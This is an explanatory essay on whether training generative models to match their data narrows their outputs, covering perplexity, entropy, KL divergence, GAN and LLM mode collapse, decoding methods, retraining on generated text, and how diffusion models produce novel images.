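# Epistemic mode collapse: does training generative models to match their data suppress new outputs?

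## The argument and the terms it uses

Generative models are computer programs that learn statistical patterns from a large collection of text or images and then produce similar text or images. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models, which produce text. Some people argue that training generative models to match their data closely makes them settle on safe, repetitive outputs and stop producing new ideas, a worry loosely called "epistemic mode collapse." Others reply that most of what disappears is error.

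The repetition is easy to observe. Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, asked 105 language models from more than twenty labs to "pick a word", and "serendipity" made up 46% of the answers, though thousands of other words would have done as well. The harm is less obvious, since few people need a chatbot's random words to vary. Repetition is a bigger problem for a scientist who asks ten times for a hypothesis and gets the same one each time.

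### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. A sampling procedure draws one token according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats. The probability of a whole text is the product of the steps:

P(x) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(x_L | x₁ … x_L₋₁)

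Here L is the number of tokens and the bar means "given".

Suppose the prompt is "Name a tree", and the model gives oak a probability of 1/2, maple 1/4, birch 1/8 and baobab 1/8. In 800 runs, sampling yields about 400 oaks and 100 baobabs. A setting called temperature changes these odds without changing the model. It raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. At 0.5, oak has a probability of 73% and baobab below 5%; at 2, oak has 37% and baobab 18%. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token at every step and so produces "oak" every time.

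Repetitive outputs therefore don't prove that the model itself is repetitive, since the person running it may have chosen settings that remove the variety. There can be good reason to do this. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) set the temperature to zero for its final human evaluations because that worked better than higher temperatures.

Developers train these models in stages. Pretraining produces a base model, which has learned only to predict text. Post-training is all the training that follows. It can use example answers, preferences between answers, or reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second model, fitted to human judgments, scores the outputs. Developers often add a penalty for differing from the reference model, which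 is the model as it was when reinforcement learning began.

### Perplexity, entropy and KL divergence

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a given text, on average per token. If a model q gives a text of L tokens the probability q(x), then

perplexity = q(x)^(−1/L)

If a model gives the first token of a two-token text a probability of 1/2 and the second 1/8, the product is 1/16 and the perplexity is 4, the same as if there had been four equally likely tokens at each step.

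A perplexity score means little unless one knows whose text the model is scoring. Low perplexity on unseen human writing indicates that the model predicts well. *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (Franca and Tong, 2026) examines a different practice, in which researchers score a model's own outputs with a second, fixed model. Under that practice, a generator gets the best possible score by always producing the sequence to which the second model assigns the highest probability.

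Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is:

H(P) = −Σ P(x) log₂ P(x)

The tree distribution has an entropy of 1.75 bits. Four equally likely trees would give 2 bits, and a model that always answers "oak" gives 0. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives about 3.4, which means the tree model is about as varied as one that picks evenly among 3.4 trees. But entropy counts "oak" and "an oak tree" as two separate outputs. The Vendi score accounts for similarity and estimates how many clearly different outputs a sample contains, called the number of effective modes.

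Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution is from another:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ (P(x)/Q(x))

KL divergence is not symmetric, and much of the later argument depends on that. Suppose the data P are half oaks and half maples, and the model Q answers "oak" 99% of the time and "maple" 1%. With the data as the standard (the forward direction, KL(P‖Q)), the divergence is 2.3 bits. With the model as the standard (the reverse direction, KL(Q‖P)), it is 0.9 bits. If the model stops producing maples altogether, the forward divergence becomes infinite, while the reverse divergence rises to 1 bit. Ian Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) explains that forward KL favours a model with high probability everywhere the data occur, while reverse KL favours one with low probability wherever they do not.

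### Where "mode collapse" comes from

The term "mode collapse" comes from image generation. In *Generative Adversarial Nets*, Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) trained two neural networks against each other. The generator turns random numbers into images, and the discriminator estimates the probability that an image is real rather than generated. Training makes the discriminator better at telling the two apart and the generator better at producing images that the discriminator misclassifies as real. In theory, this contest has one solution, in which the generated images follow the distribution of the training data exactly. In practice, a generator could start turning many different random inputs into the same image, a failure that Goodfellow and colleagues nicknamed "the Helvetica scenario".

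A mode is a peak in a probability distribution; photographs of dogs might have one for each breed. *Convergence Problems with Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (2018) explains that mode collapse occurs when the data has many peaks but the generator produces samples from only some of them. According to the *NIPS 2016 Tutorial*, total collapse was rare, but generators often collapsed partially, repeating the same colours across images or showing the same dog from several angles.

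Against a fixed discriminator, the generator does best by producing only the image that the discriminator scores as most likely to be real. The discriminator then learns to reject that image, the generator switches to another, and the cycle can repeat. The tutorial concludes that the training procedure was at fault. Many researchers had blamed the kind of divergence that these systems minimise, but generators trained to minimise an approximation of forward KL also dropped modes. The original mode collapse was therefore a failure to match the data, and it doesn't support the idea that matching the data narrows what a model produces.

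The term "mode collapse" came to text generation with adversarial training. *MaskGAN* (2018), a text generator trained against a discriminator, could produce film reviews like "It is a very funny film that is very funny" when its settings were bad. Reinforcement learning then raised a similar problem for ordinary language models. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* included a KL penalty partly to stop the model from "collapsing to a single mode". Korbak and Perez (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, argued that maximizing reward without such a penalty must lead to "distribution collapse".

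Later that year, Conjecture's *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022) applied the older term to text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model tuned to follow instructions. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, the model strongly favoured 97, while the base model's probabilities were close to even. The post's author first attributed this to RLHF, then added a correction after credible sources said that OpenAI had not used RLHF on this model. A follow-up, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, defined mode collapse in measurable terms, as a large rise in the model's confidence and a fall in its entropy.

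The meaning of "mode collapse" has not settled since. Du and Tanaka-Ishii (2026), in *Escaping Mode Collapse in LLM Generation via Geometric Regulation*, include looping within a single text. Meng, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Stability as a Liability*, call a model collapsed when nearly all its probability falls on a tiny fraction of all possible sequences. That definition is too broad, because almost every possible sequence of tokens is gibberish. Any model that writes competent English would count as collapsed, and so would the training data. Under a more useful definition, which is also the closest to the original, a model has collapsed when its outputs are much less varied than the valid outputs it should be able to give.

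### Probability, variety and distance from the training data

The argument about new ideas tends to conflate the probability of a single output, the diversity of a set of outputs, and their originality, meaning whether they are absent from the training data. A toy example shows how these differ. Suppose a model's training text contains 2,000 of the 9,000 four-digit numbers, half of them often and half rarely. The model gives each frequent number a probability of 1/2,000 and every other number, rare or absent, a probability of 1/16,000. Four simple programs then print numbers, and the model scores them.

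| What the program prints | Probability of each output under the model | Different outputs | In the training data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 1,000 frequent numbers, at random | 1/2,000 | 1,000 | Yes |
| The 1,000 rare numbers, at random | 1/16,000 | 1,000 | Yes |
| 1,000 of the absent numbers, at random | 1/16,000 | 1,000 | No |
| One absent number, every time | 1/16,000 | 1 | No |

Each row differs from the one above it in only one property. Going from frequent to rare numbers lowers the probability, going from rare to absent numbers changes the originality, and printing one absent number repeatedly removes the variety.

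Franca and Tong built a real case that is nearly as stark. Their program prints the 400 most common tokens in a collection of web text in order of frequency, then repeats the list. The output is nonsense, identical on every run, and resembles nothing a person would write. Yet its perplexity under GPT-2 Large, an older OpenAI model, is 19.6, which by this measure makes it about as predictable as genuine text from the collection (17.1) and slightly more predictable than the output of a trained text generator (20.7).

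Variety, unlike quality, also can't be seen in a single output. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out that a collapsed model's answers can each score highly, so a test that grades them one at a time doesn't detect the loss of variety. *Generative AI mode collapse*, an essay on Gwern.net, says the problem persists partly because post-training improves the default answer that a casual user sees, while the lost variety shows only across many answers.

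### Overfitting, model collapse and knowledge collapse

Overfitting happens when a model learns its training examples so closely that it predicts new text worse. An overfitted model can still produce varied output. For example, a program that prints a random training document on every run is as overfitted as possible, but its output is exactly as diverse as its data. A badly mode-collapsed model, by contrast, has failed to retain most of its data.

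Model collapse is decay across generations of models, where developers train each new model on the previous one's output. Loss of variety is one symptom, and popular writing often confuses model collapse with mode collapse. Mode collapse does not require a chain of models and could result from one round of training on purely human data. Specialists also disagree about what counts as model collapse. According to *Position* (2025), a paper on the conflicting definitions, the same results can lead one researcher to conclude that model collapse has occurred and another that it has not.

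In *Narrowing the Horizon*, Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) take the term "knowledge collapse" from the researcher Peterson, who defined it as a progressive narrowing of the information available to humans. *Doom Researching* (2026) describes the feared loop. Models produce text near the centre of their training distribution, people come to rely on that text and write more like it, and developers train the next models on what those people wrote. *RAG Collapse* (2026) gives the everyday example of a journalist who asks ChatGPT for candidates for the best film of all time and then writes the article unaided, so that the prose is human but the list comes from the model. Narrow outputs could feed such a loop, but they do not guarantee it, since people can also draw on libraries, search engines and one another.

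### What "epistemic" adds

"Epistemic mode collapse" is not an established technical term and has no agreed definition. Similar terms do little to clarify it. Peter and colleagues use "epistemic collapse" as a heading for the narrowing of accessible knowledge. *The Missing Knowledge Layer in AI* (2026) uses the same term for the habit of treating a conclusion as a fact. "Epistemic uncertainty collapse", the subject of *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, concerns how well large models estimate their own uncertainty.

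The adjective "epistemic" is still useful because it specifies the kind of variety meant. Answers can differ in wording without differing in the claims or explanations they offer, and vice versa. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* defines epistemic diversity as the range of valid answers, explanations and reasoning routes that a model makes available to its users. By this definition, a model can answer correctly and still lack diversity if it always gives the same one of several valid explanations. The "Serendipity" example is a clear case of mode collapse but hardly an epistemic one. An epistemic case would be a model that always gives the same explanation for a disputed event when historians have five.

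### The argument in four premises, and the rival claim

The worry about new ideas comes down to four premises:

1. Training rewards closeness to the training data.
2. Models trained this way give outputs narrower than that data.
3. Narrower outputs mean less exploration.
4. Valuable new ideas lie among improbable outputs, so people who use these models find fewer of them.

Premise 1 roughly describes pretraining, where the developer lowers the model's perplexity on human text. It fits post-training less well, because the reward often comes from human preferences and only the KL penalty, if there is one, keeps the model close to its starting point. Peter and colleagues report that earlier research most consistently identifies post-training as the main cause of flatter outputs. If that is right, premise 1 gives the wrong cause for most of the effect.

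Premise 2 does not follow from premise 1 alone, since a model rewarded for matching varied data should, on the face of it, be varied. In the oak-and-maple example above, dropping the maples made the forward KL divergence infinite, and Franca and Tong likewise describe forward KL as heavily penalising missed modes. Meng and colleagues are therefore wrong to argue that forward KL lets a model concentrate on part of its training data without extra penalty. Any narrowing has to come from something else, such as imperfect training, post-training or the sampling settings.

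Studies also differ in what they compare a model's outputs with. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* (2024) compares them with the model's human-written source data, as premise 2 requires, and tests whether some attribute, such as the sentiment of book reviews, varies less in the outputs. Peter and colleagues compare post-trained models with their base models. A model could pass one of these tests and fail the other. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) found that judgments about whether models agree too much can change drastically with the baseline and the set of models and questions.

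Exploration, in premise 3, means trying different outputs in search of a better one. A common measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. Suppose a varied model has a 10% chance of solving any problem on each independent attempt. Its pass@1 is 10% and its pass@10 is 65%. A collapsed model that always gives the same answer to a given problem, and is right on 20% of problems, scores 20% on both. The collapsed model is twice as good for someone who asks once, but less than a third as good for someone who asks ten times and can recognise a correct answer. Without a way to check the answers, ten different ones may be no more useful than one.

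Premise 4 is the boldest and the hardest to test. It moves from "improbable" to "new", but the table of number-printing programs shows that these are separate properties, because a rare number is improbable even though it was in the training data. The premise also assumes that the valuable ideas are improbable under the model, which may be false of an idea that nobody has written down but that follows easily from what people have written.

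The rival claim is that the outputs that disappear are mostly errors. Peter and colleagues partly agree. They write that narrowing is not a problem in itself, because post-training should make text less toxic and more accurate, and that alone may reduce the set of likely outputs. Base models also tend to drift into irrelevant material, which would have made them look more diverse than they were, so the researchers extracted the relevant key terms from each answer and measured the variety of those terms.

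But the rival claim can be true without refuting the argument. Suppose that, of 1,000 outputs, 100 are unusual, and that 95 of these are wrong and 5 are valuable discoveries. A change in training that removes all 100 removes mostly errors, but it also removes every discovery. To answer premise 4, a defender of the rival claim has to show that training removes the errors and keeps most of the good unusual outputs. Avoiding errors is easy on its own. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) describes a hypothetical model that only outputs "I am a language model" and so is never wrong.

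## What minimising perplexity rewards

Developers pretrain a language model by adjusting it to give human text a higher probability. They minimise a quantity called the loss. If Q is the model's distribution, the loss on a text x is −log₂ Q(x), so a text with a probability of 1/8 has a loss of 3 bits and a text with a probability of 1/1,024 has a loss of 10 bits. Perplexity is 2 raised to the average loss per token, so lowering the loss also lowers perplexity.

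Premise 2 is that this training leaves models narrower than their data. Pretraining lowers the perplexity of human text, not of the model's own outputs, and the two can move in opposite directions. A model with low perplexity therefore need not produce predictable text, though the term suggests that it does, which makes the premise sound plausible.

### Why the best predictor is as varied as its data

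Suppose that texts come from a data distribution P. The model's average loss on them, also called the cross-entropy, is

L(P, Q) = −Σ P(x) log₂ Q(x)

Since log₂ Q(x) equals log₂ P(x) − log₂ (P(x)/Q(x)), the sum splits in two:

L(P, Q) = −Σ P(x) log₂ P(x) + Σ P(x) log₂ (P(x)/Q(x)) = H(P) + KL(P‖Q)

H(P) is the entropy of the data, and no change to the model affects it. Training can only reduce KL(P‖Q), the forward KL divergence, which cannot fall below zero. To see why, note that log₂ t is never greater than (t − 1)/ln 2. Putting t = Q(x)/P(x) gives

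−KL(P‖Q) ≤ Σ (Q(x) − P(x))/ln 2 ≤ 0

and both sides are equal only when Q and P are identical.

The loss is therefore lowest when the model gives every text a probability equal to its frequency in the data. A text that makes up one millionth of the data should make up one millionth of the outputs. This also holds when the model predicts one token at a time, because a text's probability is the product of its token probabilities, which makes its loss the sum of its token losses.

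Developers never have P, only a finite collection of texts. *Locally Typical Sampling* (Meister, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) points out that standard training minimises the cross-entropy against that collection. A model that fitted the collection perfectly would only reproduce its texts, so its output would be varied but unoriginal.

A small example shows how heavily the loss penalises collapse. Suppose a prompt has four valid continuations, each one token long, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 in the data. Three models assign them different probabilities:

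| Model | Probabilities it assigns | Perplexity on the data | Perplexity on its own outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Even | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Collapsed | 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 16.0 | 1.2 |

The faithful model's average loss on the data is 0.4 × 1.32 + 0.3 × 1.74 + 0.2 × 2.32 + 0.1 × 3.32 = 1.85 bits, which gives a perplexity of 2^1.85, or 3.6. The collapsed model's loss is only 0.04 bits on the most common continuation but 6.64 bits on each of the others, which make up 60% of the data. Its average loss is 4.0 bits, a perplexity of 16, so training would push it away from collapse.

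The ranking reverses when perplexity is measured on the models' own outputs. The collapsed model nearly always produces the continuation to which it assigns a probability of 97%, so its outputs have a perplexity of 1.2. Anyone who judged the three models by this measure would pick the collapsed one.

The even model also shows that the loss is lopsided, since spreading probability too evenly adds only 0.15 bits, whereas concentrating it adds 2.16. The loss also penalises nonsense lightly. A model that produces gibberish a fifth of the time, and otherwise produces outputs in the right proportions, has a perplexity of 4.5 on the data, compared with 16 for the collapsed model. If imperfect pretraining has a characteristic fault, this arithmetic suggests that the fault is producing nonsense rather than concentrating on the likeliest outputs.

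### What happens when people select for low perplexity

As the tree example showed, greedy decoding makes even a varied model repeat itself. In effect, it selects for low perplexity. If the faithful model always outputs its most probable continuation, the output has a perplexity of 1/0.4, or 2.5, under that model. The data has a perplexity of 3.6, and no other way of choosing outputs gives a perplexity below 2.5.

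Beam search looks further ahead than greedy decoding by keeping several partial texts, extending each, and retaining those with the highest total probability. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, tested both on GPT-2 Large. They gave the model the openings of web documents it had not trained on and generated 5,000 continuations of up to 200 tokens with each method. They also tried plain sampling, which draws from the model's full distribution, and their own method, nucleus sampling. Nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen share, such as 95%, and draws only from that set.

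| Text | Perplexity under GPT-2 Large | Share ending in a repeated phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 12.4 | 0.3% |
| Greedy decoding | 1.5 | 73.7% |
| Beam search (16 partial texts) | 1.5 | 28.9% |
| Plain sampling | 22.7 | 0.2% |
| Nucleus sampling (95%) | 13.1 | 0.4% |

Nearly three-quarters of the greedy texts ended in a loop, repeating the same phrase at least three times in a row. In one example, beam search continued a story about English-speaking unicorns by repeating the name of a Mexican university. Holtzman and colleagues found that each repetition of a phrase made the model more likely to repeat it again. This held for the vast majority of phrases they tried, including random ones. A method that always takes the most likely option stays in the loop, whereas sampling will eventually draw a different token.

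Holtzman and colleagues also argued that larger models were unlikely to solve the problem, because training on individual words forces a model "to favor the lowest common denominator". The cross-entropy decomposition contradicts this, since the best word-by-word predictor reproduces the whole distribution. Their own measurements contradict it too, because plain sampling produced text with a perplexity of 22.7, which is less predictable than human writing. The dullness came from searching for probable text, while the flaw in GPT-2 itself was incoherence.

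### Why typical text is not the most probable text

Meister and colleagues use a biased coin to explain why the most probable text is so unlike ordinary text. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely sequence of 100 flips is all heads. That sequence is about 11 million times as likely as any particular sequence with 60 heads and 40 tails. But there are about 10²⁸ such sequences, and together they have a probability of 8%, while 100 heads will in practice never occur.

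In information theory, sequences with roughly the expected mix of heads and tails belong to the typical set. Their surprise per flip is close to the coin's entropy, and as sequences get longer, nearly all the probability falls within this set. The all-heads sequence lies outside it because it is too predictable, with a perplexity of 1.67 compared with about 1.96 for a typical sequence.

Language has the same structure, with far more options at each step. In an extreme case cited by Meister and colleagues, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) found that the most probable output in machine translation was usually the empty string. Each extra token multiplies an output's probability by a number below one. If a correct 30-token translation has an average probability of 1/2 per token, its total probability is about one in a billion. If the model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of stopping immediately, the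 empty string is about a million times as probable as that translation, even though the model will produce some translation 999 times out of 1,000.

Meister and colleagues then applied a stricter test, checking whether human writing is typical word by word. Using models trained for three writing tasks, they compared the surprise of each token in human text with the average surprise predicted by the model at that point. The differences clustered around zero. People neither choose the most predictable word every time nor string together very surprising ones, perhaps because surprising words are easy to misunderstand and predictable ones convey little information. The lack of information in predictable words would also help explain why highly probable text is dull.

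At each step, their sampling method therefore keeps the tokens whose surprise is closest to the expected value, which can exclude the most likely token as well as very unlikely ones. In story writing it produced less repetition than some common settings, but people rated all the methods about the same, between 4.09 and 4.15, against 4.12 for human stories.

### Whether real base models match their data

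The mathematics describes a perfect predictor, but real models are imperfect. Testing premise 2 directly requires comparing a model's outputs with its own training data, which most developers keep secret. Wu and Farnia (*Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?*, 2026) used three small open models whose data are public (OLMo, Pythia and GPT-Neo, each with 1 to 1.3 billion parameters). They gave each model short prefixes from the training texts and compared its continuations with those in the data.

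A training set seldom contains many continuations of the same prefix, so Wu and Farnia couldn't measure variety one prefix at a time. Instead they pooled 20,000 prefixes with one continuation each. A separate model converted every prefix and continuation into a list of numbers, such that similar texts got similar numbers. For any two examples, Wu and Farnia multiplied the similarity of the prefixes by the similarity of the continuations, and they entered the results in a large matrix, K_XY. The entropy of such a matrix, computed from its eigenvalues, is low when the examples are mostly alike and high when they are mostly different. Subtracting the entropy of the matrix for the prefixes alone, K_X, leaves the variety that the prefixes do not account for:

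H(Y|X) = H(K_XY/n) − H(K_X/n)

Here n is the number of examples. Raising e to the power of the expression above gives an effective number of outputs, a version of the Vendi score that accounts for differences between prompts.

| Source of the continuations | OLMo | Pythia | GPT-Neo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 338.6 | 262.6 | 260.0 |
| Plain sampling | 297.3 | 241.8 | 238.5 |
| Nucleus sampling (90%) | 287.3 | 232.2 | 229.6 |
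| Greedy decoding | 218.9 | 176.4 | 179.4 |

With plain sampling, the models' output fell short of their data in variety by 12% (OLMo) and 8% (Pythia and GPT-Neo). Greedy decoding widened the shortfall to 31–35%. By this measure, the choice of decoding method accounts for most, but not all, of the variety that greedy output lacks.

The score describes the whole pool, so a score of 297 does not mean that OLMo has 297 continuations available for each prefix. The score also rises with the size of the pool. For the training data of a larger model, OLMo-3-7B, it went from 87 with 2,500 examples to 339 with 20,000, so only scores from pools of the same size can be meaningfully compared.

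A simpler count also found less variety in OLMo's output than in its training data. Wu and Farnia searched OLMo's continuations for the names of 192 countries and calculated how many equally common names would give the same entropy. The result was 54 for the training data, 42 for plain sampling and 27 for greedy decoding. "UK" and "United States" together made up 40% of the country names in greedy output but 13% of those in the data. The order was the same for sports and occupations. However, plain sampling's main score was less than 5% below the data's in this run, rather than 12%.

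The gap doesn't seem to be confined to very small models, since OLMo-3-7B also fell 12% short. It also appears in images. Pictures from the image generator SDXL had an effective number of 30, compared with 41 for real photographs with the same captions.

The main limitation is that the texts were short. The main experiments used three-token prefixes and two-token continuations, and the variations used prefixes of three to five tokens and continuations of two to four. That is enough to measure variety in the next word or two, but not in explanations or ideas. Wu and Farnia therefore repeated the test with prefixes of 8 to 32 tokens and continuations of 16 to 64. Plain sampling fell short in every case, by 1.5% to 11%. The gap was smallest with long prefixes, which leave fewer plausible ways to continue. Even in these tests, they compared the text in two-token pieces, so the score could miss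 whether two passages made the same point.

The plain samples may also not have been plain. Wu and Farnia describe turning off nucleus sampling, but the Hugging Face software they used has long limited sampling by default to the 50 most likely tokens at each step, and they do not say whether they turned that off too. Another of their results suggests that they may not have. To match the variety of the data, they had to raise OLMo's temperature to about 1.9. Sampling from the full vocabulary of some 50,000 tokens at that temperature normally produces near-gibberish, yet the text was only slightly harder for an independent model to predict than the training data (an average loss of 4.94 against 4.68). If the 50-token limit was on, it could explain much of the gap, which would then come from the sampling settings rather than from what the models had learned. Rerunning the test without the limit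 would settle this.

### Too much entropy and too little valid variety

Other researchers have found an excess rather than a shortfall. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, gave base models the first 128 tokens of a Wikipedia passage, a story or a computer program and had them continue it. The models came from four families, including Pythia, and had between 410 million and 72 billion parameters. At each step, Cao and colleagues compared the entropy of the model's predictions on its own text with its loss on the human text.

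A perfect model's entropy would equal its loss. In the experiments, entropy was higher than the loss, and the gap grew as the text got longer. The loss equals H(P), the entropy of human text, plus a KL divergence that can't be negative, so it is never lower than H(P). A model whose entropy exceeds its loss must therefore be *more* spread out than human text. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) had already reported this upward drift in GPT-2 and an older type of network.

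Cao and colleagues attribute the drift to errors that build up. A model has to give some probability to a huge number of rare tokens, so it eventually draws one that makes little sense. That token becomes part of the text the model must continue, which makes its next predictions worse. Scaling up helps little. For text, they estimate that cutting the error by a factor of ten could take ten billion times as much data. The error shrinks faster for computer code, possibly because code has fewer rare items.

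The two findings can both be true because they use different measures. Entropy counts every distinct string, including gibberish, while Wu and Farnia's score discounts strings with similar meanings. The leaky model in the four-continuation example has more entropy than the data, yet it produces each valid continuation less often than it should.

LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, found this pattern using an artificial language. Nobody knows the true probability of an English sentence, so they trained a version of GPT-2 on 1.5 million sentences and treated its output as a language with known probabilities. They then trained new models on a million sequences from that language and tested them on 500,000 others. The new models gave most of the unseen sequences too little probability, and underestimated the rarest ones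 most. They gave too much to ill-formed sequences, which the researchers had made by corrupting good ones, and not to the most common sequences. More training data reduced the problem but did not remove it.

The experiment used small models and an artificial language, so it doesn't show how large the effect is in current systems. Base models may well underproduce rare, valid text, as premise 2 requires, but on this evidence they produce noise in its place rather than safe, typical text.

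Developers usually deal with the noise by truncation, which discards improbable tokens before sampling. This removes rare valid continuations along with the gibberish. Cao and colleagues found that truncation lowered entropy but raised the loss on human text, as one would expect if it also removed things that people write. Instruction tuning had the same effect and left the largest models with too little entropy. The trade-off may be avoidable. Cao and colleagues proved that a model could reduce its excess entropy without increasing its loss if another system could predict how much entropy each possible next token would lead to, but they describe the procedure as impractical.

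### Retraining on predictable text

Selecting for low perplexity does more lasting damage when the selected text becomes training data. In *Learning by Surprise*, Gambetta, Gezici and colleagues (2024) studied this with four open models, chiefly Llama2-7B. In each round, the model continued each of 1,000 human-written, 64-token openings with up to 64 tokens of its own. They then fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on the results and started the next round with the updated model.

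After ten rounds, the variety of words within each text, measured as normalised entropy, had fallen by about 7.5%. Accuracy on a common-sense test, where the task is to identify the sensible ending to a short passage, had dropped by 23% of its original value. Some outputs had turned into loops such as "The church is a The church is a". Fine-tuning on human documents instead caused no decline in word variety.

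Gambetta and colleagues suspected that the decline came from training on text that was too predictable for the model, so they chose the training texts by perplexity. In each round they used the current model to score a pool of human and generated documents, and kept the 1,000 that were hardest for it to predict. This largely prevented the decline. Word variety stayed about as high as with randomly chosen human documents, and common-sense accuracy was slightly higher.

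That result offers only a limited remedy for training on generated text, because nearly all the documents the filter selected were written by humans. Much of the benefit may have come from keeping the model's own output out of the training set. The filter did improve on a random choice of human documents in one respect, by leaving the model's next-token probabilities less concentrated.

Gambetta and colleagues ran a second experiment to separate the effect of a document's perplexity from the effect of who wrote it. They took 10,000 human documents and 10,000 written by Llama2-7B, sorted each collection by perplexity, and divided it into ten equal groups. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on each of the 20 groups. In both collections, models trained on more predictable (lower-perplexity) documents concentrated more of their probability on a few tokens, and more often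 gave a single token a probability above 99%. Training on generated documents did more harm than training on human ones, but predictable human documents also did harm.

The choice of data changed, but the fine-tuned models were still minimising their loss on the data they received. A repetitive model achieves the lowest loss on repetitive data, so we can't conclude that minimising perplexity causes collapse. Predictable documents may also differ from surprising ones in other ways. The Wikipedia texts, for instance, were generally easier to predict than the scientific abstracts, and Llama2-7B may have seen some of them during pretraining.

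Gambetta and colleagues generated text at a temperature of 0.6, with both nucleus sampling and a limit of 50 tokens, so the model's output had lost much of its variety before any retraining began. Each round then trained the next model on this narrowed output, and the same settings narrowed it again. With plain sampling, the text could well become noisier each round instead of more repetitive, given the excess entropy that Cao and colleagues found in base models.

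## Whether a model that fits its training data can produce anything new

A model that perfectly fitted its training examples would only copy them, however varied they were, but one that perfectly fitted the distribution they came from could also produce new examples.

Suppose a source prints all 9,000 four-digit numbers equally often, and a training set contains 2,000 different ones. A model that fits the source perfectly gives every number a probability of 1/9,000, so seven-ninths of its outputs are not in the training set. If the model instead fits the training set perfectly, it gives each of those 2,000 numbers a probability of 1/2,000 and never produces any others.

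Training lowers the loss on the training set, where the copying model has a loss of 11.0 bits per number compared with 13.1. Taken literally, the training objective therefore favours copying. On new numbers from the source, the copying model's loss is infinite because it gives most of them a probability of zero. Real models sometimes copy, but much of what they produce is new. The reasons are clearest for image models, where the best possible solution to the training problem has an exact formula.

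### Why a perfectly trained image model would copy

Many image generators are diffusion models. To train one, developers add random noise to pictures, from a trace to enough to erase the picture completely, and teach a neural network to estimate the clean picture from the noisy one. To generate a picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes it gradually, using the network's estimate at each step.

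Kamb and Ganguli (2025), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, explain what would happen if those estimates were as good as possible. Training minimises the average squared difference between the estimate and the clean picture. With a finite training set, the best estimate is a weighted average of the training pictures:

estimate(x) = Σ wᵢ xᵢ, where wᵢ is proportional to exp(−‖x − a·xᵢ‖² / 2σ²)

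Here x is the noisy picture, xᵢ is training picture i, σ² is the amount of noise, and a = √(1 − σ²) is the factor by which the noising process has scaled down the original. The weight wᵢ is the probability that x started out as training picture i.

In a simple example, each picture is a single pixel, and the training set has two pictures, black (−1) and white (+1). The noisy pixel has a value of 0.2. At σ² = 0.5, white has a weight of 64%. If the pixel is still at 0.2 when the noise has fallen to σ² = 0.1, white has a weight of 98%. Each step moves the pixel towards the weighted average, which brings it closer to white and raises white's weight further.

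With full-sized pictures, the same feedback continues until one training picture has all the weight, and the model outputs a copy of it. The starting noise determines which picture it copies. Such a model would therefore be as diverse as its training set but have no originality. Kamb and Ganguli conclude that any originality in a diffusion model must come from failing to reach its training objective.

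### How a limited view produces mosaics

The networks that Kamb and Ganguli studied fail in a particular way because of how they are built. They are convolutional, so they compute each output pixel from a limited neighbourhood of input pixels (locality) and apply the same calculation everywhere in the picture. As a result, if the input shifts to the left, so does the output (translational equivariance). Kamb and Ganguli worked out the best estimate a network could make under each constraint.

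Equivariance alone would only let the model produce shifted copies of training pictures. Locality has a much larger effect. The estimate for a pixel depends only on the patch around it, so the weights come from comparing that patch with patches of the training pictures. The feedback then works on each area separately, and distant parts of one picture can match different training pictures. When both constraints apply, a patch can also come from anywhere in a training picture, so the model produces a mosaic of training patches in a new arrangement.

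Kamb and Ganguli proved that each pixel in a finished mosaic has the colour at the centre of the training patch that most resembles its surroundings. In their simplest example, the training set contains two pictures, one all black and one all white. An exact fit could produce only those two. With 3 × 3-pixel patches, however, a picture satisfies the rule if every pixel has the majority colour of the patch centred on it.

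Vertical stripes at least two pixels wide pass this test. In the 3 × 3 block centred on a pixel at the edge of a stripe, six of the nine pixels share that pixel's colour. On a 32 × 32 grid whose edges wrap around, nearly 4.9 million patterns of vertical stripes pass, and blobs and other shapes add more.

These pictures are all new, but they aren't necessarily valid. If the source only ever produces solid black or solid white, every striped picture is an error. Networks trained on pictures of clothing produced trousers with three legs and tops with three arms. In the last stages of generation, the patches in these networks were less than about five pixels wide, too small to show how many legs or sleeves a garment already had. Kamb and Ganguli's equations predicted these mistakes in individual pictures. A model that only copied its training pictures would avoid such mistakes, but it wouldn't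 produce any new clothes.

### How well the theory predicts real networks

To test the theory, Kamb and Ganguli gave the same starting noise to their equations and to trained networks, then compared the results. They used small pictures of handwritten digits, clothing, everyday objects and faces, and measured agreement with r², which is 1 when the prediction is perfect. According to the paper's abstract, the median r² for the best-matching network was between 0.94 and 0.96 on all four collections, but the results section gives lower figures for clothing (0.93) and everyday objects (0.90). Even the lower figures are striking, because the equations predict specific new pictures and not just general statistics.

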